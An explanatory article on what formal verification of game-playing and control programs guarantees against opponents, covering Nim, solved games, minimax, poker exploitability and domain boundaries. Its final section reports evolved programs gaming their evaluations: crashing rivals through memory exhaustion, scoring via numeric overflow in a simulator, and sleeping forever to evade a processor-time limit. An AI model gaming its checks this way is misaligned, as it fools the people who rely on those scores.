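# What formal verification of a narrow AI guarantees against an opponent

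## What a guarantee against an opponent says

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets an exact description of how it should behave. A narrow AI is a program for one well-defined task, such as playing checkers, playing poker or steering one aircraft away from another. For some of these programs, researchers can prove that the program will meet its description whatever an opponent does, which no number of practice games could show. The opponent need not be hostile. In a card game it is a person who wants to win, while for a collision-avoidance controller it is the pilot of the other aircraft, who also wants to avoid a collision but whose next turn the controller cannot determine.

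A game here consists of positions, the legal moves in each position, a rule for whose turn it is, and a result at the end. A strategy is a rule that gives the player's move in every situation it can reach, so it must include replies to moves the opponent may never make. A specification is an exact statement of what the system must or must not do, written so that a machine can check it. "Never loses from the standard starting position" and "never comes within 150 metres of the other aircraft" are specifications, but "plays well" is too vague to be one.

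### The form of the claim

Every guarantee against an opponent is an if-then statement about a strategy, a specification, and an opponent model, which is the set of behaviours open to the opponent. The guarantee is that if the game follows the stated rules from the stated starting position, and the opponent's behaviour is any member of that set, then the resulting play meets the specification. Changing any of these elements produces a different claim, which needs its own proof.

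The claim also fixes the strategy before the opponent's behaviour, so it covers even an opponent who has read the strategy beforehand and prepared against it.

Suppose a program is tested in 10,000 games and loses none. If the opponents were drawn independently from some population, then with 95 per cent confidence the program's chance of losing to another opponent drawn from it is below about 0.03 per cent. That is useful to know, but it doesn't apply to someone who looks for weaknesses, because that opponent is not a random draw. If a losing line exists and the program always answers the same moves in the same way, such an opponent needs to find the line only once to win every game after that. A single counterexample refutes a "for all" claim, but testing can prove the claim only by covering every case.

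Most interesting games have far too many cases to check one by one, so a proof has to deal with them in bulk. It can do this with an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (Allis, 1994) gives an example borrowed from Douglas Hofstadter. Starting from the string MI, a solver may add a U after a final I, double everything after the M, replace III with U, or delete UU. The puzzle is whether the solver can ever reach MU. A computer that searches for a route will run forever, because the rules generate infinitely many strings. An invariant settles the question without a search, because the number of I's is never a multiple of three. The number starts at one, doubling it or subtracting three cannot turn it into a multiple of three, and the other two rules leave it unchanged. MU has zero I's, and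 zero is a multiple of three, so no solver can reach it.

### Nim with heaps of 3, 4 and 5

Nim, unlike the puzzle, has an opponent, and is the standard example of a complete guarantee. Objects lie on a table in heaps, and two players take turns removing one or more objects from a single heap, up to the whole heap. Whoever takes the last object on the table wins. Bouton (1901), in *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory*, found the rule for perfect play and proved it in five pages.

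In an example with heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the player who wants the guarantee moves first. To find the exclusive-or (XOR) of the heap sizes, we write them in binary, one above the other, and put a 1 under each column that has an odd number of 1s and a 0 under each of the others.

```
3   =  0 1 1
4   =  1 0 0
5   =  1 0 1
XOR =  0 1 0   (that is, 2)
```

The player reduces the heap of 3 to 1. The heaps are now 001, 100 and 101 in binary. Every column has an even number of 1s, so the XOR is 0. Bouton calls such a position a "safe combination", meaning one that is safe to leave for the opponent, and his printed list includes 1, 4, 5. Of the twelve legal opening moves, only this one lets the player force a win.

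The opponent has ten legal replies. In each case the XOR becomes non-zero and the player has a move that brings it back to 0:

| The opponent leaves | XOR | The player then leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 5 | 1 | 0, 4, 4 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 7 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 6 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1, 1, 5 | 5 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 5 | 4 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 4, 4 | 1 | 0, 4, 4 |
| 1, 4, 3 | 6 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1, 4, 2 | 7 | 1, 3, 2 |
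| 1, 4, 1 | 4 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 4, 0 | 5 | 1, 1, 0 |

If the order of the heaps is ignored, the last column contains only three positions: two heaps of 4, two heaps of 1, and heaps of 1, 2 and 3. One could continue from there by hand, but Bouton's argument makes that unnecessary and works for any number of heaps of any size.

1. From an XOR of 0, every legal move produces a non-zero XOR. A move changes exactly one heap, so at least one binary digit of that heap changes, and the column containing that digit goes from even to odd.
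2. From a non-zero XOR, some legal move produces 0. Call the XOR s and find its leftmost 1. Some heap h has a 1 in that column. Replace h by the XOR of h and s. The leftmost digit to change goes from 1 to 0, so the new number is smaller than h whatever happens to the digits on its right, and the player can reach it by removing objects. The XOR of the whole table is now 0.
3. The game ends, because every move removes something. After the first move ten objects remain, so at most ten more moves follow. An empty table has XOR 0. The opponent always leaves a non-zero XOR and therefore can never be the one who empties the table. The player takes the last object.

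The invariant is "the XOR is 0 whenever the opponent is to move". Unlike in the letter puzzle, the opponent's move breaks the property every turn, and the player's reply restores it by returning the XOR to 0. Each full round leaves the player able to restore it again.

None of these steps depends on how the opponent chooses a move. A beginner, a mathematician consulting Bouton's paper and a computer of unlimited speed all have the same ten replies, and all lose. But the guarantee does depend on the starting position. There are 680 ways to set up three non-empty heaps of at most 15 objects each. Of these, 35 are safe combinations, from which the second player can force a win. The other 645 make up the first player's winning region, the set of states from which a player can meet the specification whatever the opponent does.

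The proof also relies on the rule that each move touches one heap. Suppose that the opponent, facing 1, 4, 5, takes one object from the heap of 1 and another from the heap of 5. This leaves the player to move with two heaps of 4, whose XOR is 0. No legal move restores the invariant, and the opponent can now win with legal moves by copying each of the player's moves in the other heap. The theorem is still true, but it does not cover this game. If the rules allowed both sides to draw from two heaps at once, the right opening from 3, 4, 5 would instead leave three heaps of 3.

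A change of specification can do similar damage. Bouton showed that nearly all the safe combinations in Nim stay the same when taking the last object loses instead of wins. The exceptions are that two piles of one object each stop being safe, while one or three such piles become safe. A program built for the ordinary game would play this version perfectly almost to the end and then make a losing move.

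Nim also shows how far trained skill can fall short of a proof, since its exact winning rule fits in a line of code. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained Nim players in the style of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself with a neural network guiding its search. The players became proficient only on boards with fewer than ten heaps, though the researchers say one would have anticipated fifty or more. On larger boards, the network judged who was winning no better than chance. They trace the trouble to parity, whether a count is odd or even. If a small part of a Nim position is hidden, the rest carries no information about who is winning, whereas a partly hidden Go board still gives a fair indication. The finding covers one family of training methods without special modifications, and it does not show that no network could learn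 the game.

### How much of a game a solution covers

Few games have a formula like Nim's. For the rest, researchers speak of "solving" a game, which can mean claims of very different strength. All of them start from the game value, the result each side can force when both play perfectly. Allis sorted the claims into levels that are still in use.

A game is ultra-weakly solved when its value from the starting position is known, even if nothing else is. The usual example is Hex, a board game in which two players each try to connect a pair of opposite sides. Hex cannot end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the first player must have a winning strategy. This proof can't support a guarantee about a program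 because it doesn't provide a strategy for the program to run.

A game is weakly solved when a known strategy secures the game value from the starting position against every legal reply. Checkers is weakly solved, and its value is a draw. A game is strongly solved when the best move is known in every legal position, including positions that sensible play would never reach, as in tic-tac-toe and Nim. Allis adds that the strategy must run on reasonable resources, meaning roughly a good computer and a few minutes per move. Without that condition, chess would count as solved, because a program could play it perfectly by searching every possible continuation to the end, although the search would take impractically long.

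Weak and strong solutions differ when the opponent errs. A weak solver of tic-tac-toe only has to draw, so it may ignore a winning square that the opponent leaves open. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) announces a weak solution of the full 8×8 game, with a draw as its value. The program is meant never to lose, but the solution does not guarantee that it will take advantage of a blunder.

Takizawa suggested in that paper that a useful category was missing in between, and he later defined it in *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024). A semi-strong solution gives the exact value of every position that can arise when at least one side plays perfectly and the other plays anything, and the best move wherever the perfect side is to play. A program with such a solution exploits every mistake that changes the value. It has no guarantee in positions that arise only after both sides have made mistakes, which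 matters if the program has to take over a game somebody else began. For Connect Four, Takizawa found this set of positions to be about nine thousand times smaller than a published strong solution. For Othello on a 6×6 board, he completed the semi-strong solution, but his attempt to list all reachable positions ran out of storage after more than four trillion.

### A floor, and what lies above it

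A complete specification determines the right move in every position, as Bouton's rule does for Nim. A partial specification only rules out certain outcomes, such as losing, crashing, or letting two aircraft come too close. Outside small games, most of the specifications people verify are partial. A system can satisfy a partial specification without doing anything useful, as when an aircraft satisfies "never collide in the air" by never leaving the ground.

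A guaranteed draw is likewise a lower bound on the result. A program with this guarantee may not beat weak players, or even try to. The guarantee is empty when the game value is a loss, as it is for the second player in Nim with heaps of 3, 4 and 5, because any strategy secures at least that value. Allis notes that a program can solve a game and still show no skill when it plays the side that loses under perfect play. In poker, chance and hidden cards make it impossible to guarantee the result of any one hand, so the bound applies to the average result. Researchers measure how far a strategy falls short of this bound by its exploitability, which is the average gain of a perfect counter-strategy over the game value.

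Even a strong solution doesn't always determine which move to play. Nine Men's Morris, an old board game of placing and sliding pieces, is a draw with perfect play, and in many positions several moves keep the draw. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a way of ranking those moves so that a fallible opponent is more likely to make a mistake than if the program chose among them at random. The draw is guaranteed against any opponent, but a proof about all legal replies can't establish the better chance of winning, because that depends on how fallible players behave.

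The best move also depends on the specification. If an Othello program only has to win, winning by two discs is as good as winning by forty. If the score counts, the best moves may differ, and Takizawa points out that the two scoring rules then define different games.

### What the proof takes on trust

A reader can check Bouton's argument in an afternoon, but checking a proof that covers a billion positions requires a program, called a verifier. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. A sound verifier may still fail to prove a true property, which wastes effort but doesn't mislead anyone.

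A guarantee also depends on its trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not check. For a program that plays Nim, this includes the code that reads the heap sizes off the table, the compiler, the processor, and the written version of the rules, since a proof about mistyped rules may not hold for the real game. Takizawa acknowledges that he cannot rule out processor or memory faults in the Othello computation, but says that nearly all of it ran on machines with error-correcting memory and that a stray fault would be very unlikely to overturn the draw. This is a reasonable answer about hardware, but it does not address a possible programming mistake in Edax, the existing Othello program that he modified to solve some 1.5 billion positions. Such a mistake would recur every time the same software ran, on any machine.

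The usual remedy is a certificate, which is stored evidence for a result that a separate, simpler program can check. Takizawa distinguishes this certificate from the table of values and moves that a playing program consults. The program can play from the table alone, but checking that the table's entries are correct also requires refutations of the rejected moves, either stored or recomputed by the verifier.

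## Choosing which opponents the guarantee must cover

A wider opponent model makes a guarantee more valuable but harder to prove. If the model puts no limits on the opponent, some guarantees become impossible. No poker program can break even against a good player who sees its cards, and no aircraft can keep its distance from another with unlimited speed. Most proofs use one or more of the following five models.

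| Opponent model | What the proof must cover | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Any legal play | Every strategy the rules allow | A move outside the rules, or a look at hidden information |
| Play drawn from known probabilities | Every random outcome, weighted by its probability | A wrong estimate, or an opponent who changes habits |
| A limited number of games | Every strategy, over at most N games | More than N games |
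| Limited computation | Every method of attack that finishes within time t | A better method or more computing power |
| Limited physical power | Every movement or disturbance up to a stated size | A larger one |

Bouton's proof for Nim uses the first model. Nim has no chance and no hidden information, so a fixed reply to each position is enough and the guarantee holds in every single game. In games with hidden cards or simultaneous moves, a predictable player usually loses, so the strategy has to randomise, and the guarantee depends on what the opponent knows.

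### What the opponent knows

The usual guarantee for a randomised strategy covers opponents who know the strategy but can't predict its random choices. In rock-paper-scissors played for one unit a game, for example, a player who always chooses rock loses to anyone who notices. A player who chooses each move with probability 1/3 breaks even on average against any opponent who can't predict the individual choices, even one who knows the probabilities. An opponent who can predict the choices wins every game.

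This is a practical concern for software because an opponent may be able to get a copy of the program and run it in advance. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can simulate another. A copy that uses the same random numbers as the original reveals its next move, while a copy that draws its own reveals only the probabilities, which the guarantee already allows the opponent to know.

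### Exploitability and the minimax theorem

Let u(σ, τ) be the player's average result with strategy σ against an opponent's strategy τ. In a zero-sum game, whatever one side wins the other loses, so the opponent wants u to be as small as possible. If the player reveals σ first, the best result it can achieve is the maximum over σ of the minimum over τ of u(σ, τ). If the opponent reveals τ first, it is the minimum over τ of the maximum over σ. The player can't do worse in the second case, because it knows τ when it chooses σ.

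John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two results are equal in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, as long as both sides may randomise. This is the minimax theorem:

```
max over σ of [ min over τ of u(σ, τ) ]  =  min over τ of [ max over σ of u(σ, τ) ]  =  v
```

The common number v is the game value. In rock-paper-scissors without randomising, the left side is −1 and the right side is +1, because whoever chooses second wins. With randomising, both are 0. A player who uses an optimal strategy therefore loses nothing by publishing it. The equality can fail in games with infinitely many strategies, so a designer whose opponent chooses from a continuous range has to check that a value exists.

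Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, give the formula for exploitability:

```
exploitability(σ) = v − min over τ of u(σ, τ)
```

For example, a player who chooses rock 40 per cent of the time and paper and scissors 30 per cent each has an exploitability of 0.1. The worst opponent always plays paper, which wins 40 per cent of games and loses 30 per cent.

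The formula covers every possible opponent, but a computer can check it without trying them all. Against a fixed σ, some strategy that doesn't randomise always does at least as well as any other. A program can find such a strategy in one long calculation, working backwards from the end of the game and choosing the opponent's best action at each decision, given what the opponent can see there.

Exploitability measures average results, but the user may care about something else. In *Repeated zero-sum games with budget*, Sørensen considers games that repeat until one side runs out of money, and notes that optimal play may then depend on how much each side has won or lost. If a program must avoid bankruptcy, its specification needs to include that requirement.

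### Play drawn from known probabilities

Suppose the opponent is the one who plays rock 40 per cent of the time, and the program knows it. The program should always play paper, which gains an average of 0.1 units a game. The proof is a short calculation that doesn't consider the worst case. If the opponent switches to always playing scissors, the program loses every game, so its exploitability is 1, the highest possible in this game.

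The same thing happens in poker. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) computed best responses to several flawed players of Leduc hold'em, a small research poker game with a six-card deck. Of the strategies they plotted, the best response to the least flawed player was the most exploitable. A well-prepared adversary could beat it for 3.01 chips a hand. Against a player close to perfect, the options in many decisions are worth almost the same, but a best response commits entirely to one of them, which another player can punish.

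A designer who doesn't know the opponent's probabilities can assume a distribution over them. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) gives an exact algorithm for the Dirichlet distribution, a common way to describe uncertainty about a set of probabilities. The resulting strategy is optimal on average over the assumed opponents but may do badly against one the designer considered unlikely.

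### A limited number of games: Cepheus

Cepheus is a program for heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises. In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved* that they had "essentially weakly solved" the game. The game has 3.19 × 10^14 decision points, so they could not write down an exact solution and used successive approximation instead.

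The method keeps a running total of "regret" for each action, which is how much better the program would have done by choosing that action in the past. The program chooses actions with higher positive regret more often. The researchers ran 1,579 rounds of this on 200 computers, which took 68.5 days. They then calculated the strategy that does best against the program and found that it wins an average of 0.000986 big blinds a hand. (The big blind is a forced bet used as the unit of stakes.) The same calculation puts the value of the game to the dealer between 0.0877 and 0.0897 big blinds a hand.

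An exact solution would have an exploitability of zero. To judge whether the difference matters, Bowling and colleagues asked if a person could detect it in a lifetime of play:

1. Playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years gives 200 × 12 × 365 × 70 = 61,320,000 hands.
2. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. The average over all these hands has a standard deviation of 5 / √61,320,000, or about 0.00064.
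3. A one-sided test at 95 per cent confidence requires a difference of 1.64 standard deviations, which is 0.00105 big blinds a hand.

The exploitability of Cepheus is just below this threshold. A person who made the best move at every decision for 70 years would expect to finish about 60,500 big blinds ahead, with a standard deviation of about 39,200. Cepheus would still come out ahead in about 6 per cent of such lifetimes. The opponent's winnings would pass the 95 per cent test, and so distinguish Cepheus from an exact solution, in about 46 per cent of those lifetimes.

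A computer can play far more hands. The following figures are for an opponent with the perfect counter-strategy, under the same assumptions:

| Hands played | Opponent's expected winnings (big blinds) | Standard deviation | Chance that Cepheus is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 million | 60,500 | 39,200 | 6% |
| 1 billion | 986,000 | 158,000 | less than one in a billion |
| 10 billion | 9.86 million | 500,000 | practically zero |

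At a thousand hands a second, a billion hands take less than twelve days. The bound on the average loss per hand still holds, but the total loss grows with every hand, while the variation due to luck grows only with the square root of the number of hands. If a program plays a hundred times as many hands, its exploitability must fall to a tenth to remain undetectable, and to a hundredth to keep the total expected loss below the same fixed amount. The limit also has to count the hands played by every copy of the program, since an opponent can play many copies at once.

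Ordinary matches would not have given these numbers. In the extended *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) compared the exploitability of older programs with their losses against Cepheus. Hyperborean 2009 lost 0.0189 big blinds a hand to Cepheus, less than the 0.0225 its 2008 predecessor lost, but its exploitability was higher, at 0.441 compared with 0.267. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 0.75. The researchers attribute the rise in exploitability to a technique that solves a simplified version of the game in fragments, with no guarantee about the whole.

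Davis (2015) objects that exploitability doesn't measure how likely the worst case is. He therefore tested strategies against "pretty-good responses", which are opponents with only a limited ability to exploit. This seems right for predicting results against people. The 39,564 accounts that played Cepheus on its website lost 0.17 big blinds a hand on average, and few of their owners can have come near the perfect counter-strategy. But the website also let visitors inspect Cepheus's strategy, so a guarantee that covered only such limited opponents would depend on no visitor making good use of what they saw.

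### Limited computation

Cryptographers rarely try to protect a system against every possible opponent, because an opponent with unlimited time can try every key. They prove the narrower claim that any attacker who runs for time at most t succeeds with probability at most ε, provided that a certain mathematical problem is hard. The proof is usually a reduction, which shows how to turn any attacker who does better than ε into a program that solves the hard problem in about the same time. If no such program exists, then no such attacker exists.

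A secret key of 128 random bits has 2^128 possible values, so an attacker who makes 2^80 different guesses finds it with probability 2^80 / 2^128 = 2^−48, or about one in 281 trillion. Those guesses would take about 38,000 years at a trillion a second, but a million machines of that speed would need two weeks. The choice of t is therefore a judgement about how much computation opponents can do.

The calculation covers only guessing. The hardness assumption has to rule out every cleverer method, and nobody has proved that assumption for the ciphers in common use. Cryptographers rely on it because many people have tried to break these ciphers and failed. The key must also be as random as the claim requires. If a faulty generator can produce only 2^40 different keys, an attacker who knows the fault can find the key in at most 2^40 guesses, far fewer than 2^80.

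A poker program needs this kind of guarantee for its random choices. Computers usually generate random-looking numbers from a starting number called the seed, using a formula. A 32-bit seed allows about 4.3 billion sequences. An opponent who knows the program can discard those that don't fit the moves so far and predict the rest of the game. A cryptographic generator with a long seed prevents this for opponents within the time limit. They can gain at most about ε times the difference between the best and worst possible results. If they could gain more, playing against the program could distinguish the generator's numbers from truly random ones, which the hardness assumption rules out.

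The claim that an opponent lacks the time to find a flaw in the strategy itself is much harder to justify. In a finite game, the best counter-strategy to a given strategy is fixed. Someone may compute it over several months, or train a program to approximate it, and anyone can then use the result with almost no further computation. The limit t would have to include all the preparation anyone might do, and game programs seldom come with a proof that finding their flaws takes a long time.

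### Limited physical power

A controller usually faces opponents and disturbances that obey physical limits. The proof assumes a bound on them, such as a maximum speed or wind force, and must then cover everything they could do within that bound at every moment.

Suppose a drone must never come within 150 metres of another aircraft while in the air, and needs ten seconds to land. The other aircraft flies at no more than 60 metres a second. In ten seconds it can come at most 600 metres closer, so the drone is safe if it begins to land while the other aircraft is at least 750 metres away. The proof doesn't have to list the other aircraft's possible paths, because none of them can close the distance faster than a straight line at full speed.

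If the other aircraft flies at 61 metres a second, it can be 140 metres away when the drone lands, and the guarantee fails. No proof about the controller can show that 60 metres a second is the right limit, so the limit has to come from the aircraft's design, regulations or measurements, with a margin for error. Wind has no strict maximum, so engineers choose a bound that gusts seldom exceed. The full claim then combines a proof for winds within the bound with an estimate of how often the wind exceeds it.

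Researchers use the same form for small changes to a neural network's input, with a bound on how much an opponent can change each number in it.

### Two opponents who work together

The minimax theorem applies to two players. With three, a strategy that looks safe may offer no protection. Suppose each of three players secretly chooses heads or tails. If one player chooses differently from the other two, that player pays each of them one unit. If all three match, nobody pays.

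If everyone flips a fair coin, each player breaks even on average. A player has a one-in-four chance of being the odd one out and losing two units, and a one-in-two chance of gaining one unit because someone else is. No player can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the value of the game, on average, against any opponent.

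Two of the players can agree beforehand on a secret list of coin flips and always show the same side. Whatever the third player does, he differs from them half the time and loses one unit a game on average. Each partner's choices, taken separately, are still fair coin flips. In effect, the third player is playing a two-player game against the pair, and the value of that game to him is −1 rather than 0. In poker, the partners could also tell each other their cards.

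Equilibrium strategies can fail without any collusion. "Everyone shows heads" is an equilibrium of this game, and so is "everyone shows tails". A program that always shows heads loses two units every game if the other players all show tails. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) argues that an equilibrium strategy can do arbitrarily badly with more than two players, but that preparing only for the worst case is too cautious. As a compromise, it assumes that each opponent acts in the most harmful way with some probability and otherwise acts in their own interest. The guarantee depends on that probability, which the designer has to choose.

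Programs can still play such games well. Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, but it has no worst-case bound like the one for Cepheus.

### Exploiting weak opponents safely

A strategy that secures the game value may win very little from a bad player. A best response to an estimate of that player's strategy could win more, but it has no safety guarantee if the estimate is wrong, as Liu, Wu and colleagues point out in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (2022). Ganzfried and Sandholm first conjectured that no program could exploit an opponent without risking the game value, but they later disproved this in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), as Jeary and Turrini recount.

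In their method, an opponent gives a "gift" by playing a strategy that isn't a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the player. The player adds up the value of these gifts and may risk up to that amount on strategies that exploit the opponent.

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move does equally well against the even mixture. A safe player can therefore only break even against someone who always plays rock. Suppose the rules add a fourth move, "thumb", which loses to the other three. An opponent who plays thumb against the even mixture gives the player one unit. The player can then risk that unit by playing paper for certain, hoping the opponent plays rock. If the opponent plays scissors instead, the player loses the unit and returns to zero, the game value.

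In poker the player can't simply count winnings, because they may be due to luck. The algorithm credits only what the opponent's observed actions must have lost on average, assuming the opponent would have played perfectly everywhere else. In Jeary and Turrini's version, the player also needs to see the opponent's cards after each hand. In real poker a player who folds doesn't show them, and *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) measures how much a player can learn about such hidden behaviour without going below the safe minimum.

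Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms also need an exact equilibrium strategy, which is infeasible to compute for the largest poker games. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the game value with the worst-case result of the player's starting strategy. For Cepheus, that would be 0.000986 big blinds a hand below the game value. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) also allows the starting strategy to be exploitable, and requires only that adapting to the opponent doesn't make it more exploitable.

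Li and Huang offer a weaker guarantee that is easier to check. Their program may lose an average of up to a fixed budget per hand, whether or not the opponent has given anything away. Before using a new strategy, the program calculates its exploitability and rejects the strategy if the result is over budget. A wrong model of the opponent can therefore reduce the program's winnings but can't raise its expected loss above the budget. In Leduc hold'em, the check took about three milliseconds.

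With a budget of 0.15 chips a hand, the program gained an average of 0.209 chips a hand over 24 flawed opponents, compared with 1.169 for a player who knew each opponent exactly. A simpler method that used the full best response half the time gained slightly more, 0.227, but at one point played a strategy with an exploitability of 2.04. Li and Huang also tested their program against an opponent who calculated a new best response whenever the program changed strategy. The program's worst expected loss in any hand was 0.063 chips. Without the budget, it lost an average of 1.79 chips a hand.

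The check requires fully calculating the worst opponent, and Li and Huang have applied it only to small games. Even in those games, the program needs many hands to identify a real weakness with confidence. Of twelve opponents who deviated slightly in many situations, it exploited one after 800 hands and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, it gained nothing from three opponents whose blunders were worth at least 1.30 chips a hand to a perfect exploiter, because the situation where they blundered came up too rarely in 800 hands.

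## Fixing the boundary of the domain

The limits in the previous section apply to an opponent who plays the game, but a proof also needs a description of the game itself. This description, called the domain boundary, sets out the rules, starting positions, interfaces and physical conditions within which the proof holds. A theorem covers only the cases in its description, whereas human players can manage with an incomplete one. FIDE, the international chess federation, admits in the preface to an edition of its Laws of Chess that they "cannot cover all possible situations that may arise during a game", and expects people to settle the rest by looking at similar cases.

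The checklist below has one question for each part of the boundary. The last column gives the answers for a program that plays Nim from heaps of 3, 4 and 5.

| Item | Question to ask | Answer for the Nim program |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | What may each side do, and does every legal move lead to a position that the proof covers? | Remove n objects from one heap, where n is at least 1 and at most the size of the heap |
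| Starting positions | Where can play begin, and does anything that happened earlier matter? | Heaps of 3, 4 and 5, program to move; no earlier history matters |
| Rule variants | Which version of the rules applies, and what ends the game? | Whoever takes the last object wins |
| Clock and memory | How long may each side take, and how much memory can a legal move make the program use? | One minute a move; three numbers no larger than 5 |
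| Interface | In what form do moves arrive, and what happens to a message that isn't a legal move? | A heap and a number n; an invalid message loses the game |
| Stored state | Who can read or change the position, the strategy and the program? | Anyone can read them; only the program can change the position, and nobody can change the rest during a game |

### Messages that are not moves

Suppose the Nim program subtracts whatever n it receives, without checking it. After the program's opening move, the heaps are 1, 4 and 5. An opponent who sends n = −2 for the first heap turns the 1 back into a 3. The XOR is no longer 0, so the program has a good reply, which is to reduce the heap to 1 again. The opponent can keep sending −2 forever. The program never loses this game, but it never wins either, because the last step of Bouton's proof relies on every move removing something.

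Sending n = 0 does more damage, because the heaps remain 1, 4 and 5 but it becomes the program's turn, and the opponent can then force a win. An input check that accepts only whole numbers from 1 to the size of the heap stops both tricks. The boundary must also include a penalty for invalid messages, since an opponent with unlimited retries could still keep the game from finishing.

### Which rules: the fifty-move draw

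Chess endgame tables list the result of perfect play for every arrangement of a few pieces. A computer finds these results by working backwards from the final positions. Complete tables exist for up to seven pieces, including the kings. They are strong solutions, but only for the version of chess their makers programmed.

Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw if the last fifty moves by each side included no capture or pawn move. Makers of endgame tables count in plies (moves by one side), so the limit is 100 plies. *Depth to Mate and the 50-Move Rule* (Huntington and Haworth, 2015) lists positions where the rule changes the result. In one, White has a king on d2 and bishops on e3 and h5, Black has a king on e4 and a knight on b1, and White is to move.

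1. Without the fifty-move rule, White can force checkmate in 143 plies, which is on White's 72nd move.
2. There are no pawns, so only a capture restarts the count. Against the best defence, White can't take the knight before ply 119, which is White's 60th move.
3. Black can claim a draw on Black's 50th move, at ply 100. White's forced win has become a draw.

The fifty-move rule often turns wins into draws in the endgame of two bishops against a knight. Of the positions that White wins without the rule, 21 per cent become draws when White is to move and 48 per cent when Black is. With a second black knight, the figures are 50 and 71 per cent. The rule doesn't affect endgames with four pieces or fewer, because their longest forced mates take fewer than 100 plies.

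The result also depends on the year and the type of competition. For a few years around 1990, the federation allowed 75 moves in the endgame of two bishops against a knight, which was enough for White to win this position. It returned to 50 in 1992. In international correspondence chess, players can claim the result in the tables without applying the fifty-move rule when seven pieces or fewer remain, so the position is still a win there.

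A program that plays Black also needs a way to claim the draw, because the arbiter ends the game automatically only after 75 moves. If the program has no command for this, White takes the knight on move 60 and goes on to win, even though the program has made no bad move on the board.

The rule also makes the game's history part of the position. Huntington and Haworth give an example with a white king on d4, white bishops on a6 and d6, a black king on a8 and a black knight on g1, with White to move. If no plies have passed since the last capture, White mates by the sixth move. If 90 have passed, the sixth move comes one ply too late, so White should instead take the knight on the fifth move, which restarts the count, and mate by the 23rd. A program given only the board would aim for the faster mate and allow a draw.

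Including the fifty-move rule in the model solves this problem. The widely used Syzygy tables record the distance to the next winning capture, pawn move or mate, instead of the distance to mate alone. According to *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement by the chess website Lichess, this allows perfect play with regard to the outcome even under the fifty-move rule. The tables have five possible results instead of three, adding the "cursed win", where a player can force mate but the opponent can claim a draw first, and the "blessed loss", which is the same situation for the opponent. Huntington's tables go further and give the distance to mate for every value of the fifty-move count.

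The tables also leave out positions where a player may still castle, according to *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing*, the manual for python-chess, a programming library that reads them. The right to castle depends on whether the king or rook has moved earlier in the game, which the arrangement of the pieces doesn't show. The intended solution to an endgame puzzle by Erik Pogosyants ends with White castling to give checkmate, and the tables have no entry for it. To handle this limit, a program only needs to check its input. It uses the tables only when neither side can castle, and makes no claim about other positions.

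A player can also claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. A program that gets closer to its goal with every move won't repeat a position, but if it takes over a game from someone else, it may reach a position that has already occurred twice. The guarantee then requires either the full record of the game or a starting point just after a capture or pawn move, since no earlier position can recur after either move.

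The domain must also be closed, meaning that no legal move leads out of it. A program that enters a seven-piece endgame needs the table for those seven pieces and, according to the python-chess documentation, the tables for every combination of pieces that captures can produce.

### The unbounded board

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes by Lehman and colleagues, describes a 1997 tournament in a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin. The students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One entry was a neural network produced by simulated evolution, in which more successful programs leave more offspring. The network could specify moves with very large coordinates, and it evolved to win many games by making an extremely distant first move. Rival programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant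 square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match.

A program that stores the whole rectangle around the stones, at one byte per square, needs about 100 megabytes if one stone is 10,000 squares from the others both horizontally and vertically. If the distance is a million squares, it needs a terabyte.

A proof about the rules of five-in-a-row wouldn't have saved the rivals, because the distant move was legal and the failure was in how they used memory. An input check alone can't fix this, because a program that refuses a legal move is no longer playing the agreed game. The proof's model must also include the memory each move uses. If a program stores a list of stones instead of a grid, with 64 bits for each coordinate, each stone takes 16 bytes wherever it is on the board, and a thousand stones take 16 kilobytes.

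Even this doesn't cover an infinite board, since a coordinate can have more digits than any computer can store. The organisers would have to limit coordinates to 64 bits, and the program could then check each message against that limit. With both changes, an opponent could no longer beat the program by making it run out of memory.

The check has to reject an oversized number rather than shorten it. The same collection describes a 1997 project to evolve software that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier. The evolved controllers produced forces so large that the computer's number format rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, and the controllers scored almost perfectly. For a controller, the boundary should therefore specify the range of every number that enters the calculation.

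A game clock should measure elapsed time rather than the opponent's computation, or the opponent could stall indefinitely by doing nothing. GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, was run in one project with a limit on processor time. It produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses no processor time.

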